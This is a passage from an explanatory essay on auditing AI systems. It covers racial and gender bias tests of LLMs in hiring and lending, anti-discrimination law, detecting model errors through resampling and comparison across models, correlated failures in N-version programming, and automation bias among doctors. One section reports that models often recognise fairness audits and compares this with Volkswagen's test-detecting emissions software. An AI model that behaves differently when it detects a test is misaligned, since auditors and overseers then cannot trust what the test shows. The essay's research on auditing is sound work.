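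Removing names from résumés doesn't fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges. In models whose internals they could access, they located the patterns of internal activity associated with race and sex and neutralised them, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

The wording of the job advertisement matters as well. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates over white ones, while language about "cultural fit" disadvantaged non-white candidates. If an auditor averaged over many advertisements, these opposite effects might cancel out and make the model look fair.

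Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the most sceptical results in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants showed a significant gap after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial or gender gap they measured.

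An audit may find nothing because it is too weak, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of the data to see whether their method would detect them. It reliably found the larger gaps but not ones as small as earlier researchers had reported. With more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but not in lending or medicine. They also used short prompts without the company descriptions that had triggered bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The newer models may be fairer, or the test may have left out whatever triggers the bias.

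Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a large racial gap by mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do much worse, but the applications with Black names in that part of the experiment differed from those with white names. The gap vanished when they compared comparable applications. Because all the data were available, they could find the error and rerun the test.

### What an audit can miss

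Researchers can test a general-purpose LLM because anyone can pay to use it. They usually can't test the product an employer has bought, which may combine a model with hidden instructions, keyword filters and a scoring formula, and whose results may go to a recruiter who reads only the first page. A fair model could be part of an unfair system, and a biased model wouldn't affect candidates whom a filter had already removed. Covert résumé audits test the whole process as applicants experience it, though they can't show which part is at fault.

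Outcome data can be even harder to obtain than access. The health audit needed later medical records, and a comparable hiring audit would need data on how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which employers don't have. Name-swapping avoids this problem because two otherwise identical résumés deserve the same answer, whatever it is. But it detects only discrimination triggered by the name, and would miss a pointless requirement like the diploma at Duke Power.

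A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Because the software behaved consistently, repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed these excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

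LLMs can often detect that they are being audited. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request to rank four identical applications under different names and asked, in an open question, what the request was for. The models' responses identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the rate fell to 2%.

This doesn't prove that the models treated applicants more equally because they recognised the test. They also ranked applicants equally when they differed only in a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties. An earlier experiment with requests for charitable aid found disparities several times larger in disguised tests than in obvious ones, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in hiring, lending or medicine even when they disguised the test. Their results do show that an obvious audit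 may reveal nothing, since ranking identical applicants equally doesn't show how a model would rank applicants who differ.

Human employers could also change their behaviour if they knew about an audit, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan kept theirs secret. Auditors can avoid this problem by using records of decisions made in normal use. The health algorithm had scored the patients long before anyone checked the scores for discrimination, and the police had filled in their forms years before Jung and colleagues analysed them.

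### What the law requires

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Employers can be liable for disparate treatment or disparate impact. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but people who believe an employer's rule has harmed them can still sue.

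The Act doesn't require employers to submit to audits by outsiders. According to Kline and colleagues, courts haven't settled whether organisations that send fictitious applicants have the right to sue over what they find, and it is unclear whether statistics from such a study would be enough to win a case alone. The statistics might still help a regulator decide where to look. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Act, can bring a charge even if nobody has complained, but it did so only about 13 times a year between 2016 and 2019.

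Lawsuits can give the other side access to a company's records. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

New York City has gone further with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. These audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, or how highly it scores them. They don't have to check whether the scores predict performance at work, so a tool could pass while ranking candidates by something irrelevant to the job. The comparisons also wouldn't separate justified differences from unjustified ones, which Jung and colleagues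 try to do.

The European Union's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, classifies recruitment software as high-risk. High-risk systems require conformity assessments (checks that they meet the law's standards) and continued monitoring. Their developers must also keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs, which regulators can demand to see. These rules come closer to the stored records and trained inspectors that Mullainathan wanted, but they give independent researchers no general right to the kind of access his team had.

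## Can asking again, or asking another model, expose a mistake?

Researchers found the health algorithm's error by comparing its scores with patients' medical records, but few organisations have comparable records for most of their decisions. An easier check for someone using an LLM is to ask it the same question several times, or ask a different model, and treat disagreement as a warning. Asking the same model again exposes errors that vary between answers but not errors that repeat. Asking a different model exposes some of the repeated errors, though fewer than it would if models made mistakes independently.

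### Asking the same model again

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues set out the best-known version of this check in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They wanted to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. When they asked an LLM for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

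The method has three steps. The user samples several answers to the same question. A program then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the program measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the simplest version, if a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*,

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

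If six answers out of ten are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0, whether they are G12C or G12D.

Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests the method as one of several safeguards for hospitals, because answers that agree are more trustworthy. That is true on average, but a clinician who checks only the answers that vary will miss the ones the model gets wrong the same way every time.

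Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more with random word choice turned on. If the most probable answer was wrong, they called it a self-consistent error when all 15 samples meant the same thing and an inconsistent error when any differed in meaning. They mixed equal numbers of each kind of error with correct answers and tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

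Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector uses | Score on inconsistent errors | Score on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
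| The model's own opinion of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy mostly did worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. This is probably because some correct answers vary a little, while these errors by definition don't, so the detector tends to rate the errors as safer than correct answers.

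The detector that reads the model's internal activity held up best, but it is a small program that needs access to the inside of the model and must first be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained it on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, its score on repeated errors fell to 0.69–0.79.

They also counted errors in nine models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that continues, asking again will catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes.

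The models in these tests date from 2024 and had at most 72 billion parameters. Results from 2026 are mixed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sampled repeatedly from the best model in one comparison and found that its errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples, so it mostly failed on the same questions each time. But the best models' mistakes on the easy prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* were intermittent. Current models may still repeat their errors on hard questions but seldom on easy ones.

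### How many judges is a group worth?

If ten answers share their errors, they contain less information than ten independent opinions. To see how much less, suppose that *N* judges estimate the same quantity, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

With *M* independent judges it would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of judges:

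*N*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and no more.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges count as | 10 judges count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this by having ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even 40 copies were equivalent to fewer than 1.5. The ten-copy market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone.

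Each copy could see the market price before it bet, which might have made the copies' bets more alike. But errors were also correlated when models answered separately, from 0.59 for copies of Llama to 0.83 for copies of Mistral 7B. Separate copies make their random choices independently, so their errors are correlated only because a model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. The correlation between different models averaged 0.40, which makes ten models about as informative as 2.2 models with independent errors.

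Raising the temperature, which makes the model pick less probable words more often, reduced the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Raising it further reduced the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62% because the copies now made extra random mistakes.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to a late stage of training, when developers teach a model to favour the kinds of answer that raters prefer. They compared versions of the model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

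These figures all come from small samples of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, on which models may repeat their errors unusually often. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide to how well a group votes or bets.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

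Models that shared a company or an underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. A customer who buys a second model from another company can't assume that its mistakes will be different.

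Shared mistakes also distort grading. Developers often use one LLM to grade the answers of others because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose a judge model would get 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 right, including 4 that the judge gets wrong. Both models then get the same 16 questions wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 10 of those, the judge marks those 10 answers as correct. It also marks the weaker model's 4 right answers as wrong, so the weaker model scores 66 instead of 60.

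Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend checking each judge against ground truth for each model it marks.

The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. If a question requires halving a number at the end, a wrong option that gives the unhalved number will attract more errors than the other two. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they compared 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would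 match. On a scale where 0 means agreement no greater than chance and 1 means the most agreement possible, the pairs still scored about 0.14, so tempting options don't account for all of the agreement. Some of the rest may come from hard questions, because their baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on any question in a benchmark.

A result from Tan and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error every time on only 9.6% of them. The researchers concluded that self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model.

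The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Kim's 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. Tan's 9.6% is a share of all the questions that Qwen repeatedly got wrong, including those that Llama, a much larger model, got right. An error also counted as shared only if Llama gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and Llama had to write its answer rather than choose from a short list. Suppose Qwen repeats an error on 100 questions and Llama gets 30 of them wrong. If Llama's answer matches Qwen's on 60% of those 30, the models share 18 wrong answers. If Llama gives the same answer in every sample for half of those 18, the overlap is 9 questions out of 100, or 9%.

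A second model can therefore expose many errors that the first would keep repeating. Tan and colleagues raised their best detector's score on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 by adding a second model's internal activity. In a comparison of several second models, a larger one from a different family helped most.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A group of models can't supply the right answer if none of them has it. Chen measured the group's all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If all the models fail on the same 5% of questions, no vote or referee that chooses among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

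The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this rate. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, and compare two ways in which their errors might fall:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 0 | 25 |
| Exactly one wrong | 75 (25 for each model) | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 75 (25 for each pair) |
| All three wrong | 25 | 0 |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on 50 questions and each pair is wrong together on 25, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But the all-wrong rate is 25% in one and zero in the other. (A majority vote would do worse in the pattern where the models never all fail, because two of them are wrong on 75 questions.)

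Chen gave 330 competition mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 questions, or 5.2%. He then used the correlations between pairs of models to predict that rate, with a method banks have used to predict how many loans will default together. The prediction was 2.1%, or 2.3% with a more detailed version of the method. The shortfall grew with the number of models, from nothing for two to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes it to a small set of questions that every model fails, which pairwise correlations can't reveal.

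With only 17 such questions, the true all-wrong rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be marking errors. Chen's program compared each answer with a key, so a mistake in the key would fail all 67 models together. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for current models on this test. But the pattern recurred elsewhere. All the models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics questions, and 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 programming problems, which were marked by running the code.

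The format of a question strongly affects whether every model gets it wrong. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Chen found that at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. When he removed the options from 79 of the questions and made models write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10. A model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so 52 models guessing independently would almost never all be wrong. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer except by guessing. However, Chen used a panel of five LLMs to mark the written answers, and they may share mistakes of the kind that Kim and colleagues found.

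Even when every model answers a question incorrectly, the user can sometimes tell that something is wrong, for example if 67 models give 20 different answers. The dangerous case is when the models agree on the same wrong answer. Chen's rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Disagreement between models is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a way to settle the answer, because even when one model is right, the user has to work out which. In the multiple-choice science test, the best model scored 84.6%, although at least one model was right on every question. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust for each question, and none reliably beat using the best model every time. On a hard test, majority votes across all possible groups of three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best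 member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that question difficulty may likewise explain much of the evidence for shared errors among LLMs. They re-examined leaderboard data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

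They used item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, and from these it predicts how often any two test-takers should fail together. The earlier studies had accounted for ability but not difficulty. On the leaderboard where Kim had found 60% agreement, most of the excess correlation shrank or vanished once they accounted for difficulty, and some pairs of models seemed slightly less alike than chance would predict.

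Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are independent. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, it rates the questions they miss as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared uncorrelated, although they presumably share much of their design and training. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of the "hard" questions right. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes.

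Jo and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was correct for the leaderboard in question. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide in advance what counts as ordinary difficulty. On the other leaderboard, some correlation remained. The models there clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the models' similarity is real.

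For someone who only wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, both explanations are bad news. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for software. Let *b* be the chance that the maker of a piece of work gets a particular case wrong, and *t* the chance that the checker misses the error. If the two work separately, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

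(average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive whenever the cases that are hard for the maker are also hard for the checker. Suppose the two share no training or supplier, each fails on 5% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each fails on 25% of cases overall, so if their failures were independent, an error would get through in 6.25% of all cases. Instead, an error gets through in 0.25% of easy cases and 20.25% of hard ones, an average of 10.25%.

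The explanation does affect what to do next. Replacing one checker with another won't help much if a question is hard for everyone, but a different kind of checker might catch the error at once if the models share a blind spot. Ghanem suggests rule-based software or a formal proof for the faults those methods cover.

He also proposes a way to test whether a checker shares the maker's blind spots. The investigator measures how often the checker misses the maker's own errors and how often it misses errors that someone else planted. If it misses 30% of the maker's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less useful than its general record suggests. The test is fair only if the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones, and the investigator needs ground truth for the sample.

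### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. Some advocates also wanted to use agreement to test programs. They would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept any output on which the two agreed, so they wouldn't have to calculate the right answers.

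Both ideas assume that separate teams make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

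Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen because people tend to have trouble with the same things, such as values at the edge of a permitted range. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

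*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

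Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when agents from different companies had written them in different languages. Most of these failures came from one misunderstanding. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. An engineer who compared two of these programs would have seen them agree and accepted the wrong output.

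Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but kept those that at least two shared.

That experiment used only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 somewhat older models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, rising to 72% on extreme inputs such as the largest permitted value.

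Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, but only 24–27% when one model had written all the programs. Asking the model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a user who rewords a request and gets the same result has learned little about whether it is right. The researchers read the faulty code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

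Some systems can respond safely to a disagreement between two programs without identifying which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two separate programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to continue safely. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems depended on the two programs not making the same mistake.

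### Are people's errors less correlated?

A second person would be a much better check than a second model if people's mistakes were more independent than models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. He cites earlier research by Mannes and colleagues in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

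The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because the outcomes are the same for both. He also didn't calculate the human figure from the same questions, and the models are now old.

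Studies of human experts allow another estimate. If each person errs on a share *p* of cases, and a second person repeats a given error with probability *r*, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In the 2012 fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners wrongly excluded about 9% of matching pairs, and a second examiner would have repeated 19% of those errors. These rates imply a correlation of about 0.11 between examiners' errors. The rates in the later study by Hicklin and colleagues were 4.2% and 15%, which also give 0.11. That is well below the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different LLMs.

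The result is very different for the English mammograms. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6,856 women by the end of the next screening round. Each reader had, on average, chosen not to recall about 48% of these women. When one reader chose not to recall a woman, the other made the same choice about 90% of the time. The same formula gives a correlation of 0.80, as high as Chen found between repeated samples from one model.

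That needn't mean radiologists think more alike than fingerprint examiners, because no reader could have found the cancers that developed or became visible only later. How strongly two people's or two models' errors correlate depends heavily on the cases they are given. To find out whether people's errors are more independent than models' errors, researchers would have to give people and models the same cases.

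## Do people notice a machine's mistakes?

Most people who rely on a machine have no second set of decisions to compare with the machine's and no records to analyse. A doctor or caseworker sees one output at a time and decides whether to accept it. In experiments, people in this position accept many wrong outputs. They do much better if the machine fails in a simple way that they can see and they soon find out when it has failed.

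### Steady automation and wandering attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

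After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, and it occurred only when people had other work to do. People who only had to monitor the system noticed its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

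The experiment is only indirect evidence about repeated errors, because the automation failed at a constant rate but did not always miss the same malfunctions. An LLM that gets 3% of its answers wrong every week, with the errors scattered across unrelated topics, could make a busy user complacent in the same way.

Psychologists distinguish complacency from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both tendencies in experts and beginners. It concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

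### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

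Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the other three patients, the gap in correct top diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points.

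The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. The first group had correct advice on all six patients, which may explain part of the gap.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

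| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product might make fewer mistakes or more obvious ones.

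Other research comes closer to separating the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong prompts from cancer-detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified without help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which mistaken advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. That would raise a 20% error rate to about 25%, a far smaller effect than Dratsch found.

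Explanations don't reliably help people notice an AI's mistakes. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when given recommendations from a systematically biased AI, even when they also saw a visual explanation of its output. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

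People also leave some mistakes uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

None of this proves that people are worse at noticing a machine's mistakes than a colleague's. To compare the two, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as the work of an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that bad advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general habit of trusting advice. But because people wrote all the advice, the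 experiment can't show whether the kinds of mistakes that machines make are harder to notice.

### When human review works

Some experiments find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. The other four all used experts on tasks that matched their real work. When experts did show the bias on such tasks, it was much weaker. The Pakistani doctors and Dratsch's radiologists were experts and still showed the bias, so expertise doesn't always prevent it, but results from online workers probably exaggerate how careless professionals are.

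Reviewers catch errors well when they already know what the output should contain. The paper *For the record* reviews software that writes clinical notes, and reports that human review of notes from speech-recognition programs cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check the note against her memory of what the patient said, but she may still overlook an omission because nothing on the page looks wrong.

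*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also found no sign that doctors simply adopt what an LLM gives them. Some doctors received the chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. The researchers trained a program to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had no such help, and it did little better than guessing. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

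People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, GPT-4 did well on its own, but doctors with access to it showed no statistically significant improvement in reasoning over doctors with conventional resources. Other researchers have found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. To reject a machine's wrong answers without also rejecting its right ones, a reviewer needs some idea of when it fails.

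### Learning when a machine fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can acquire that knowledge. They built a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark it as defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button.

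The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't use their own expertise. They could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting pays on average when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8

Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20% of objects. If the mistakes are random, a player who accepts every answer just breaks even. If Marvin is always wrong about small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and right about everything else, a player who knows this can press the button for small circles and accept the rest. She then earns an average of 3.2 cents per object, although Marvin is no more accurate.

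Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game and found that players' choices came closer to the best possible strategy as they played more rounds. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles and then lost money on small blue ones. She needed more than 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

Scores were higher when Marvin's mistakes followed a single rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features increased. Bansal and colleagues also report that people learned better when the rule had no exceptions, so that it separated all of Marvin's mistakes from the correct answers.

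This is good evidence that a repeatable error can help an ordinary user as well as an auditor, but the game had two conditions that are often missing at work. Players learned the result of every choice immediately, whereas a caseworker who accepts a wrongful refusal may hear about it months later, or never if the claimant doesn't appeal. Players could also describe the failures by features they could see. A medical program might always fail when one laboratory value is missing from its input, but a doctor who can't see that input will notice only that it sometimes fails. Bansal and colleagues point out that this sort of mismatch makes a machine's mistakes look random to its user.

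*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers secretly made the players' AI fail in certain situations. One AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the rule switched the AI off at the right moments, and also moved their own units to lure enemies out of that corner so that the AI would keep working. The researchers suggest that a simple, consistent AI might make a better partner than a more capable one that people can't predict.

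That advantage disappears if the rule changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should make updates compatible with what users have learned to expect. An update might make a program more accurate overall but introduce mistakes in cases where users had come to trust it, and they would have no reason to start checking those cases.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have directly compared different patterns of error. The evidence that people can learn the rules behind a machine's errors comes mostly from games in which researchers had planted those rules.

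### Guessing where an LLM will fail

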